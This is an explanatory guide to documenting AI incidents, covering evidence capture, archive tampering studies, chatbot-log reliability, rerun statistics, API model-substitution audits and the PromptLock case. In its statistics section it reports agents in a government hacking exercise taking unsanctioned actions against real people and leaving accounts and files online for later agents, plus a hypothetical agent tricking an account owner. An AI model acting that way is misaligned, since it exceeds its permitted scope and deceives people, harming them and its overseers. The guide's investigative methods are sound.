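The token proves that the file existed by the stated time, provided the authority is honest and its signing key is safe. A forger can timestamp a fake conversation, but if they invent it in June, they can't get a token dated May. A timestamp is therefore most useful when the investigator gets it within minutes, before anyone has disputed the event.

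Signing a capture links it to the holder of the signing key. Webrecorder publishes a specification for signing WACZ files, and PageCrawl, a commercial archiving service, puts a signature inside each package and supplies further proofs alongside it. If an investigator signs his own capture with a key that nobody else recognizes, readers learn only that the holder of that key signed it. A signature from an established archive that visited the page itself is better, because the archive has less reason to lie.

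### How archived pages can mislead

Public archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine offer this kind of independence, but they don't always display a page as it was when captured. In *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner changed how a 2011 snapshot of the Reuters website looked to every visitor. The snapshot still depended on a web domain that nobody owned any longer, so they bought the domain and used it to supply new headlines and images. They did not break into the archive, and most of their attacks changed only what it displayed, not its stored records.

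They identified three weaknesses. Some archived pages accidentally loaded material from the live web. Browsers normally keep sites that don't trust each other apart, but the archive served them all from one address, so material from one site could interfere with another. An attacker could also sometimes supply an item that the archive had failed to save. The Wayback Machine responded by instructing visitors' browsers not to load outside material, and by adding a feature that shows how far each part of a page is in date from the snapshot.

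These measures did not fully solve the problem. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested eight archives on web pages they controlled. In seven, including the Wayback Machine, a publisher who prepared a page in advance could change its snapshot long after the capture. The exception was archive.today, which removes all scripts from its copies. The Wayback Machine was still vulnerable because its instruction to browsers did not cover all of its own pages. A publisher could also recognize visits from any of the eight archives and show them a different page from the one ordinary visitors saw.

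Perma.cc, an archive run by Harvard's law library innovation lab, patched the weakness that let snapshots load outside material, but considered disguised pages "hard to avoid". The Internet Archive and archive.today acknowledged the findings and were discussing them with Kirchner and colleagues when the paper appeared. These attacks matter most when the publisher is under investigation. An archived copy of an AI company's own page is weaker evidence if the company might have designed the page to mislead the archive, though neither paper reports that any company has done so.

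Innocent differences are much more common than tampering. An archive may save a page's text in March and its images in May, then display them together. Nelson, Weigle and their co-authors repeatedly downloaded the same archived pages and found that most did not give the same hash every time. An investigator should therefore hash the capture file on her own disk, because the hash of a page displayed by an archive may change by the next day without any tampering.

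An archive's operator can make its captures unreliable. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes how editors began debating archive.today in February 2026, after someone found that the site was using visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. On 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had replaced one of his own aliases with the name of the blog's owner in archived pages. Two days later, the editors decided to stop using the site and remove its links. There were more than 695,000 links on about 400,000 pages, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links*.

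A single proven case of tampering is enough to rule out an archive as sole evidence, because readers can't tell which of its other pages the operator has changed. One editor objected that this was the only known case at Archive.today, and that the debate closed about seven hours after the tampering was reported. The editors could show the tampering because somebody had saved the altered pages elsewhere. Archive.today later restored at least one of those pages, so without the saved copies a later visitor would have found nothing wrong with it.

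Archive.today also best resisted changes by publishers in Kirchner and colleagues' tests. Technical protection against publishers doesn't stop the archive's own operator from changing a capture, so an investigator should use two archives with different operators and keep her own capture.

### When the archive is blocked

A second archive is not always available. Many publishers now block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will use it to get their articles for free. The New York Times gave this reason in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*.

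Counts of the news outlets that block the Internet Archive vary widely. In April 2026, WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) counted 23 major news sites that block one of the archive's crawlers, the programs that visit pages to copy them. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* counted at least 241 news organizations in nine countries, besides several famous ones, that restrict the crawlers in some way. By June, Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) counted 340 local outlets alone. These figures measure different things, so they don't show how fast the blocking has grown.

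WIRED reported that Reddit also blocks the crawler, which matters for AI incidents because users often post their chatbot conversations there. The Guardian allows the crawler but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. A page's absence from the Wayback Machine is therefore weak evidence that it never existed.

### Ranking the evidence for a conversation

Private chatbot conversations are harder to document than public posts because outside archives can't access them. The table ranks six methods from strongest to weakest. "Provider" means the company that runs the chatbot, and "memory" means facts the service saves from conversations and gives to the model in later ones.

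| Method | What someone could forge | What someone could delete | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log confirmed by the provider | The provider could change or select records | The provider may have deleted the log on schedule | Whatever the provider withholds, such as the system prompt |
| 2. Attested web session | The user and the witness could invent it together | The user could delete the conversation beforehand | Anything the user hides, plus the system prompt and usually memory |
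| 3. Share link | Little, unless the service lets users edit replies | The user or the provider could withdraw the link | The system prompt, memory, personal settings and sometimes files |
| 4. Account data export | The user could edit the downloaded file | The user could delete conversations before the export | The system prompt, and sometimes memory |
| 5. Screen recording | The user could film an altered page or edit the video | The user could delete the conversation afterwards | Earlier turns and settings that the user doesn't open |
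| 6. Screenshot | The user could change any word | The user could delete the conversation afterwards | Everything outside the picture |

The provider's log comes first because it is the only one of the six that can show the hidden instructions and the model version. It is also the only one that outsiders have no control over. A company's admission that its chatbot gave a dangerous answer is believable because it goes against the company's interest, but a denial deserves less trust unless the company shows the records behind it.

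An attested web session is the best method that doesn't depend on the provider's cooperation. A witness, called a notary, takes part in the encrypted connection. In one common design, the user and the notary each hold part of the key, so neither can forge the transcript alone. Without needing to read the conversation, the notary signs a statement that the session was with a particular server, along with a kind of sealed fingerprint of the data exchanged. The TLSNotary project stresses that outsiders still have to trust the notary, which could have invented the session together with the user. They can reduce this risk by requiring statements from several independent notaries. A reporter who acts as the notary herself doesn't need to trust anyone else, but her readers have to trust her.

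Chatbot services usually store old conversations, so a user who had no witness during the original session can reopen the conversation in a new session with a witness present. This would prove what the company's server held that day, which is usually what matters, but not whether anyone had edited or deleted messages since the original session.

Attestation also lets the user reveal only part of the session. This protects privacy, but a user could reveal a shocking reply and hide the message in which he asked for exactly those words. Readers should know whether he has hidden anything and where. EthSystems' *zk-TLS* notes that TLSNotary does not yet support TLS 1.3, the current version of web encryption, and that a powerful quantum computer could forge notaries' signatures, so people should plan to renew old attestations. Reclaim Protocol already offers a product that attests the email address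 and stored memories of a ChatGPT account. Other methods often fail to capture those memories.

A share link opens a page on the provider's own site that shows a conversation. A user normally can't change the chatbot's words on that page, so it is much better evidence than a screenshot. But a prankster could write "When I ask about the weather, insult me" in his personal settings, then ask about the weather and share the result. Readers would see an innocent question and an abusive answer. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can affect its answers in a similar way without anyone intending it. A user might also regenerate an answer twenty times and share only the worst version.

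An account export is less reliable than a share link because the user can edit the file, but it can be more complete, with exact times, the name of the model and sometimes the discarded answers. It is best to use both. If the export matches what the link shows, the user is less likely to have invented the rest of the export. Someone who can only make a screen recording should reload the conversation on camera, scroll through it from the first message, and open the settings and memory pages. These steps don't rule out forgery, but they make the recording harder to fake than a screenshot.

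### One reply, from first sight to evidence package

Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions publicly on a social network. On 12 May, an investigator sees it advise someone to clean a kettle with a mixture of bleach and descaler, which can release poisonous chlorine gas. She captures the reply before analyzing it.

She opens the reply's own address, because the feed where she found it will soon show something else. She uses a fresh browser profile without logging in, so that the capture contains none of her cookies. With the recording extension running, she loads the whole thread, including the question and any earlier messages, and expands every hidden comment. She also takes a full-page screenshot. Then she saves the capture file, computes its hash, gets a timestamp and asks the Wayback Machine to save the same address. She opens the archived copy to make sure that it actually contains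 the reply, since archives often save only a login page. Her package looks like this:

| Item | What she keeps |
|---|---|
| Address | The permanent addresses of the reply, the question and the chatbot's account |
| Time | Reply posted at 13:52; capture finished at 14:07 (UTC, synchronized clock) |
| Capture file | A WACZ file of the whole thread, plus the full-page screenshot |
| Hash | A SHA-256 code for each file, with timestamp tokens from 14:10 |
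| Second archive | The address of the Wayback Machine's copy, saved at 14:13 |
| Handling record | Her name, computer and software versions, and each later copy, transfer or change |

If the network blocks the Wayback Machine, she writes down the failed attempt and tries another archive. If that fails too, she asks a colleague in a different office to make a separate capture. A colleague's capture is weaker evidence than an archive's copy because the two could be working together, but it is much better than having no second capture.

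The company deletes the reply at four o'clock, and the next day a spokesman calls the screenshot a fake. The timestamps show that the investigator's files existed almost two hours before the deletion. The Wayback Machine fetched the page itself, so to claim that she forged the reply, the company would have to explain how the same words reached an archive she doesn't control. The spokesman could argue that the archived copy changed later. That is possible in principle, but the network, not the investigator, controls that page.

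The package is good evidence that the network displayed this reply under the chatbot's account. It can't show whether the model wrote the words, an employee posted them, or a hidden instruction caused them. For that she needs the company's log, so she writes to the company the same afternoon with the reply's address and exact time, and asks it to suspend any scheduled deletion. Before publishing, she removes the questioner's name from a working copy and records the change. She publishes that version with the hash and timestamp of the original, and keeps the original for anyone entitled to check it.

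## What does it mean to reproduce a finding about an AI system's behaviour?

Suppose that, on the day the spokesman calls the kettle screenshot a fake, a reporter asks the chatbot the same question thirty times and gets safe advice every time. This doesn't prove that the dangerous reply never existed, though the company may present it that way. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a hundred answers would usually give thirty safe answers in a row, and the company may have changed the chatbot since the reply. People also use "reproduce" for several different checks, most of which can't settle whether a particular conversation took place.

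### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. The model computes each new set of probabilities from all the text so far, so a single unusual word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

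A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the answer should not vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at this setting produced 80 different answers from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

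The cause was a combination of rounding and server load. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't control. The size of the batch can change the order of the additions, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference that results can change which one the model picks. After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

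This consistency makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, open-source software for running models. The mode also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so answers can repeat even above temperature zero. Anyone with the weights could then repeat a run exactly if the original run used such a mode and somebody recorded the seed, software and hardware. The hardware matters because, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the answers. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different chain of thought.

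Repeating a run exactly helps to confirm a log, but it can't show how often a behaviour occurs, because a thousand identical runs with one seed amount to a single observation. To find out what users are likely to see, a tester has to vary the seed and use the temperature that users get.

Requests to the same product may also go to different servers. The software news site InfoQ (2025) reported that three separate bugs, including an error in routing requests, made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). Two people who sent the same prompt at the same time could therefore have received different answers and honestly disagreed about what Claude does.

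Companies also change their products without changing the model. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its programming assistant, Claude Code, that led to six weeks of complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the changes affected different users at different times, but did not affect the model's weights or the API (the interface through which other software uses the model). Someone who tried to confirm a complaint through the API could therefore have failed even with exactly the same model.

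Finally, the information and tools available to the model can change between attempts. A chatbot that searches the web may repeat a false claim one day and get it right the next because the page it found has been corrected. Saved memories differ between accounts, so a reporter who types the same words as a user may send the model a different input. An agent may delete a file in the first run that it needs in the second. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say a replay may depend on the state of the tools and the retrieval store, as well as the model's version, settings, seed and routing.

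### Five things called reproduction

| What someone does | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the original log against its hash, timestamps and other people's records | The record is probably genuine, so the event probably happened as recorded | Someone altered, lost or misrecorded something; the event may still have happened |
| Reruns the same input on the same version | This version can behave this way, and roughly how often | The behavior is rare, or the rerun lacked something the original had |
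| Resamples from a point in the transcript | The behavior was likely once the session had reached that point | The behavior was rare even from there, or the transcript leaves out something important |
| Rebuilds the scenario with new accounts, files or wording | The behavior doesn't depend on the exact original setup | The new setup missed a detail that mattered, or the behavior is rare |
| Tests another model | More than one model behaves this way | The models may differ; the original event is unaffected |

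Verifying the log is the only check that directly addresses whether the event happened. The other four measure what a system tends to do, so a failed rerun doesn't refute an event recorded in a reliable log. It may show that the event was unusual, or that the system has changed since.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that a disputed event happened. Suppose a user has only a screenshot, and a reporter gets the same bad advice in one of fifty attempts. The user's story is now more plausible, because the chatbot can give such advice. But a forger who knew about the weakness would have chosen this advice for a fake screenshot. The rerun is better evidence if it produces a detail that the user could hardly have guessed, such as the same wrong telephone number. Even then, the number in the screenshot may have come from another conversation with the chatbot.

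Resampling can also mislead because it starts after the steps that led to the critical moment. Suppose an agent reaches a locked account in one of every 200 runs and tries to trick the account's owner in 60% of resamples from that point. The 60% is correct for runs that reach a locked account, but the rate for the whole task is 0.6 ÷ 200, or 0.3%. A headline that gave only the 60% would exaggerate the risk for the whole task two-hundredfold. A headline that gave only the 0.3% would understate the risk for anyone whose agents often encounter locked accounts.

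When a report says a newspaper "reproduced" a conversation, it may mean any of these checks. Often the newspaper has typed a similar question into the current version of the product, so it has tested a rebuilt scenario and possibly a different model. The report should say which check the newspaper ran.

### How many runs are enough?

If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the chatbot gives the advice in 1% of runs, the reporter with the kettle question has a 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, chance of not seeing it in 30 runs. Her thirty safe answers are therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot never gives the advice.

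A tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if its true rate is 10%, 299 runs if the rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Even a 0.1% rate matters in a popular product, because a chatbot that answered a million such questions would give bad advice about a thousand times.

A tester who never sees a behaviour in 100 runs can still set an upper limit on its rate. The largest rate p that would produce 100 clean runs at least 5% of the time is 2.95%, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation. A report that says "we found no cases in 100 attempts" should therefore add "so the rate is probably below 3%".

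When the behavior does appear, the report should give a range as well as a percentage. AISI's *Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, provides a useful example. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. That is 8.2%. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small proportions, is

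(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed proportion, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 out of 122 runs, the interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The arithmetic is right, but the interval is misleading. It assumes that all 122 runs had the same chance of an unsanctioned action, but the exercise used seven different models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all by two of the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

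| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The combined rate of 8.2% is below the whole interval for Mythos 5, the model that caused most of the problems, so it is a poor estimate of that model's rate. The combined rate depends heavily on how many runs each model had. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, the combined rate would probably have been higher with no change in any model's behaviour.

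The table's intervals for the separate models are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and files on the public internet, with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. One bad run could therefore make the next more likely. In the extreme case, nine affected runs could all trace back to one chance event, and a new set of runs might contain no affected runs or many more. Nobody can calculate how much wider the intervals should be without a record of which runs used which accounts and files. Some runs also had a faulty task prompt, which made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

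A tester can partly avoid this problem by resetting accounts, memory and files between runs, and by reporting each model and setup separately. Counting actions instead of runs would make it worse. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs would give a misleading rate of 15.6%, because many of the actions belonged to the same few episodes.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that varying behavior can also help someone deny responsibility. A company can call any single bad answer a fluke. A measured rate is the best reply, since six bad answers in 200 are hard to dismiss that way.

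### Is the API serving the model it names?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the downloaded model and from the API, then measures how similar pairs of answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The difference between the two sources is

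D = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the API's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sources run the same model in the same way, D should be close to zero. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a real difference about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

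Providers often use quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and they may make mistakes in the settings, so a difference doesn't show that a provider cheated. Yet some of the differences were as large as those between different models. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, and its endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclosed this connection and stated that they had not shared the work with any of the providers before publication.

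Later audits looked for changes over time. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI. When they asked some of the providers about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, so outsiders still don't know the causes.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a way to detect changes to a model without log probabilities, which most endpoints don't provide. They search for short prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied at the lowest temperature. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely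 different one. A customer who hadn't read the changelog could have tested the wrong model for weeks without knowing it.

The risk is greater with resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Of the 24 endpoints they tested at three of the services, 11 failed a fingerprinting test, which compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

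Zhang and colleagues conclude only that a lower score shows that the service behaves differently, and that a fingerprint matching a different model is evidence of substitution, though not proof. Neither result shows that the operator meant to deceive anyone, and the findings don't extend to the 14 services they did not test. In an incident report, a dangerous answer from a reseller may be wrongly blamed on the company whose model the reseller names. A report could also make that company's model look safer than it is, since some shadow endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official ones.

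Tests like these can accuse honest providers too. A provider may set a different temperature, penalize repetition or add a system prompt, and each of these changes the text. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by measuring how surprising each answer is to the model that the provider claims to serve:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The tester first finds the temperature at which the z scores of all the answers balance around zero, which accounts for most of the effect of legitimate settings. The tester then counts the answers with a z score above 3. If a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model, the answers to those requests tend to remain surprising at any temperature.

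*API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 endpoints that appeared honest. When a provider used a substitute model for 10% of answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups, using 200 requests. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected no substitution in the comparisons once it had to tolerate the same honest settings. *API-TAIL* failed completely in one setup, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. This is a serious weakness for incident work because investigators often need to know whether the model was this month's release or last month's. The test also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

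For closed models, a tester can compare a reseller with the official API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) repeats five simple questions with a fixed set of answers, 250 requests in all, and compares how often each answer comes up. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses, because small changes to a prompt rarely alter that choice. Neither method helps much if the tester doubts the official provider itself, because the tester then has no trusted model for comparison.

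Another limit of these audits is that they test what an API serves today, while an incident report concerns a past conversation. A clean audit in June is therefore only weak evidence about an answer from May. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outsiders typically have to check a model afterwards, without control over the prompts, the sampling or the logs.

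### When the model is gone

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about changes to their models. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but none lets an outsider verify that the model behind the name is the one in the published safety tests. Seven also run a public chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated version the chatbot uses at a given time.

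Some model names are aliases that point to whichever version the company currently recommends. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a rerun under that name a year later would almost certainly test a different model. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing a seed doesn't solve this problem. Abraham and Bucknall note that such controls reduce variation within one version but don't keep that version in service.

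Once a provider withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer rerun the original input or resample from the transcript. They can still verify the log. They can also put the same scenario to the successor, but that tests a different model. If the successor behaves well, the provider may have fixed the fault, or the behaviour may be too rare to have appeared in the test. If the provider kept the weights, it could run the old model for an investigator, but readers would then have to trust the provider's account of the results.

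A model may remain available from another host after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Investigators can use the other host to try to reproduce a finding, but it may run a different system. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, so if a harmful answer fails to reappear there, the filter may be the reason.

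The hosting service Replicate already identifies each model version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available, so a tester who recorded the hash can later check that the model is identical. With closed models, it is practical to look up the retirement date as soon as an incident comes to light and to do the reruns first, since analysis of a saved transcript can wait. The terms of service may be an obstacle, because six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or have clauses against competing products that could cover benchmarking.

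### The minimum a report should state

A reader can't judge a rerun without eight pieces of information. Here they are for an invented second test of the kettle question, which the investigator carries out two days after the original reply:

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Exact version | The product's name only, because the company doesn't disclose the version |
| Date | 14 May, 09:00 to 17:00 UTC |
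| Settings | Default settings, web search on, a new account for each attempt |
| Full inputs | The question and all earlier messages in the thread, word for word; the system prompt is unknown |
| Number of attempts | 204 |
| Selection rule | She chose the number beforehand and counted every answer she received |
| Failures | Four attempts returned an error, and 194 answers gave safe advice |
| Grading | Two people separately marked whether each answer recommended mixing bleach with an acid, and a chemist settled two disagreements |

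Six of the 200 answers (3%, Wilson interval 1.4% to 6.4%) gave the dangerous advice. This is consistent with the reporter's thirty safe answers, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice 3% of the time would give thirty safe answers in a row about 40% of the time. The result makes the original reply more believable, but the case that the reply really appeared still depends on the archived copies.

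A report can easily omit its selection rule, which can change how the rest of the report should be read. If a chatbot shows a behavior in 1% of its answers, a tester who keeps asking has about a 95% chance of seeing it within 300 attempts. If the report then prints only the bad answer, it looks the same as a report of a chatbot that fails on the first try. Testers can legitimately search for a rare failure, as they do in security testing, as long as they report how long the search took and how they changed the prompts along the way. Two honest audits of the same chatbot can also disagree because they used different prompts, settings or selection rules.

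Grading needs the most care when the behavior is rare. Suppose five of 1,000 answers are harmful, and an automated grader catches all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about fifteen answers, ten of them harmless, so the reported rate will be three times too high. If a model did the grading, the report should name its version and print its instructions. A person should also check every flagged answer, and a random sample of the rest to see what the grader missed.

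## How should a report separate what was observed from what was inferred?

A headline can go beyond the evidence even when the reruns were carefully counted or the file was carefully examined. In late August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware". About a week later, PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University (NYU).

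### What ESET knew about PromptLock

ESET's researchers found the files on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded suspicious files with many antivirus programs. ESET's technical post describes a program that sent fixed, built-in prompts to gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download from OpenAI, and ran the scripts the model wrote in reply. The scripts could search a computer's files, copy selected data elsewhere and encrypt it. These findings are observations because anyone with the seven samples whose hashes ESET published can confirm them.

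The files alone couldn't establish who had written the program, why, or whether anyone had used it against a victim. ESET was careful to say in its post that nobody had spotted PromptLock in actual attacks, that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work, and that its data-destruction function did not seem to exist yet. ESET also discussed the danger "regardless of the intent behind PromptLock", which left the makers' purpose open.

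A file on VirusTotal may have come from a victim who found it on a computer, a criminal checking whether antivirus programs would catch it, or a researcher testing it. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the NYU team had uploaded its prototype during routine testing without clearly marking where it came from. The team's paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), calls the program a research prototype, and NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that it won't function outside a laboratory.

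On 3 September, ESET updated its post to say that the NYU prototype "closely resembles" the samples, and that this supported its earlier belief about a proof of concept. It still maintained that PromptLock was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. Whether that is right depends on what "ransomware" means. PromptLock, as a laboratory prototype, qualifies if the word covers any software built to encrypt files and demand payment, but not if it covers only software that criminals use for this. ESET did not specify in its headline which meaning it intended, and many readers will have assumed the narrower one.

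Other accounts were less careful than ESET's. iTnews reported that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware "developed by malicious actors", but ESET's post contains no such assessment. In an update to its story, Infosecurity Magazine also mentioned an initial belief that the program was criminal malware. ESET's text separated observation from inference, so its mistake was mainly the headline, which encouraged readers to make the inference themselves.

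### How accident investigators keep facts apart from causes

Accident investigators are stricter and put the facts and the explanation in separate documents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, normally publishes a preliminary report within weeks, giving the known facts but no cause. Investigators then write factual reports on subjects such as the engines, the weather and the cockpit recording, and the NTSB puts these in a public file called the docket. After that, the board's members vote on a final report, which contains the analysis and a statement of "probable cause".

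The NTSB also keeps the airline and the manufacturer out of its analysis, although they usually help collect the facts because they know the aircraft best. They can submit their own proposed conclusions, which also go into the docket. Someone who thinks the board got the cause wrong can therefore start from the same facts and argue for a different cause.

AI companies could borrow this division. A company whose chatbot misbehaved has to supply the logs, but someone else can write the conclusion. Even a company that investigates itself can publish the timeline first and the explanation later, so that it doesn't select early facts to fit a theory. The method is slow, though, and a reader who must decide today whether to stop using a product can't wait a year for a probable cause.

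### Probability and confidence

Intelligence analysts often have to make judgments before they have all the facts. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. They must state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also consider other explanations, say what evidence would change their judgment, and note when a judgment differs from an earlier one.

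For probabilities, the standard prescribes seven steps, each with two equivalent terms:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

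ICD 203 treats the probability of a claim separately from the analyst's confidence in the basis for it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a 50% chance, but the first has much better grounds. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. In August 2025, a report on PromptLock could have read: "The program is likely (55–80%) to be a prototype. We have low confidence in this judgment, because we have only the files and don't know who uploaded them."

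Confidence levels have worked less well than the probability scale. NIU (2024), a paper from the US National Intelligence University with information up to April 2019, found that ICD 203 never defined them. Agencies agreed on the levels high, moderate and low but used different criteria for them, and "moderate" seemed to become the default. The levels also confused senior readers. NIU also pointed out that probability and confidence can't be fully independent, since it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgment.

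The "because" clause is the useful part of the confidence statement above. A reader who sees only "low confidence" can't tell whether the investigators lacked logs, distrusted a witness or ran out of time. Confidence depends heavily on access in AI incidents, so the report should list what the investigators could and couldn't examine.

People can apply the same rules inconsistently. In *Better Together*, fifteen trained raters used criteria based on ICD 203 to judge 64 analytical reports on invented problems. Individual raters disagreed too much for their ratings to be reliable, but the reliability of averages across several raters was good to excellent. The paper recommends using at least three raters. A newsroom or company that has one editor check its wording should expect that editor to miss things.

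### Grading the source and the information separately

The Admiralty scale, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses, grades each piece of information twice. A letter rates the source's record from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a record that nobody can judge. A number rates the information itself from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth nobody can judge. A doubtful story from a usually reliable source would get B4.

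F and 6 mean that nobody has checked the source or the claim, though they are easy to misread as the worst grades. An unknown user's screenshot starts at F6. If a respected newspaper prints it, the letter might rise to B, but the number should stay at 6 because the newspaper has no independent knowledge of the conversation. A report should count all articles based on that screenshot as one source.

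People find it hard to grade a source and its information separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that most grades were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, which suggests that users judged the information by their opinion of the source. In a 1975 study, Samet asked US Army captains to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, based on the grades of the reports, and then to give a probability for each grade. In about a third of cases, the two answers conflicted or didn't clearly agree.

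A single letter grade for reliability also doesn't work well for an AI company, because the company may be very reliable about its own version numbers but unreliable about whether its product harmed somebody. It is better to state who made the claim, how they would know, and what they would gain if people believed it.

### Do readers understand "likely"?

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how 924 volunteers interpreted ICD 203's terms. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the official table, a third could hover over the term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the term.

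Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by how far it overlapped with the official range:

overlap = width of the shared part ÷ width from the lowest to the highest end of both ranges

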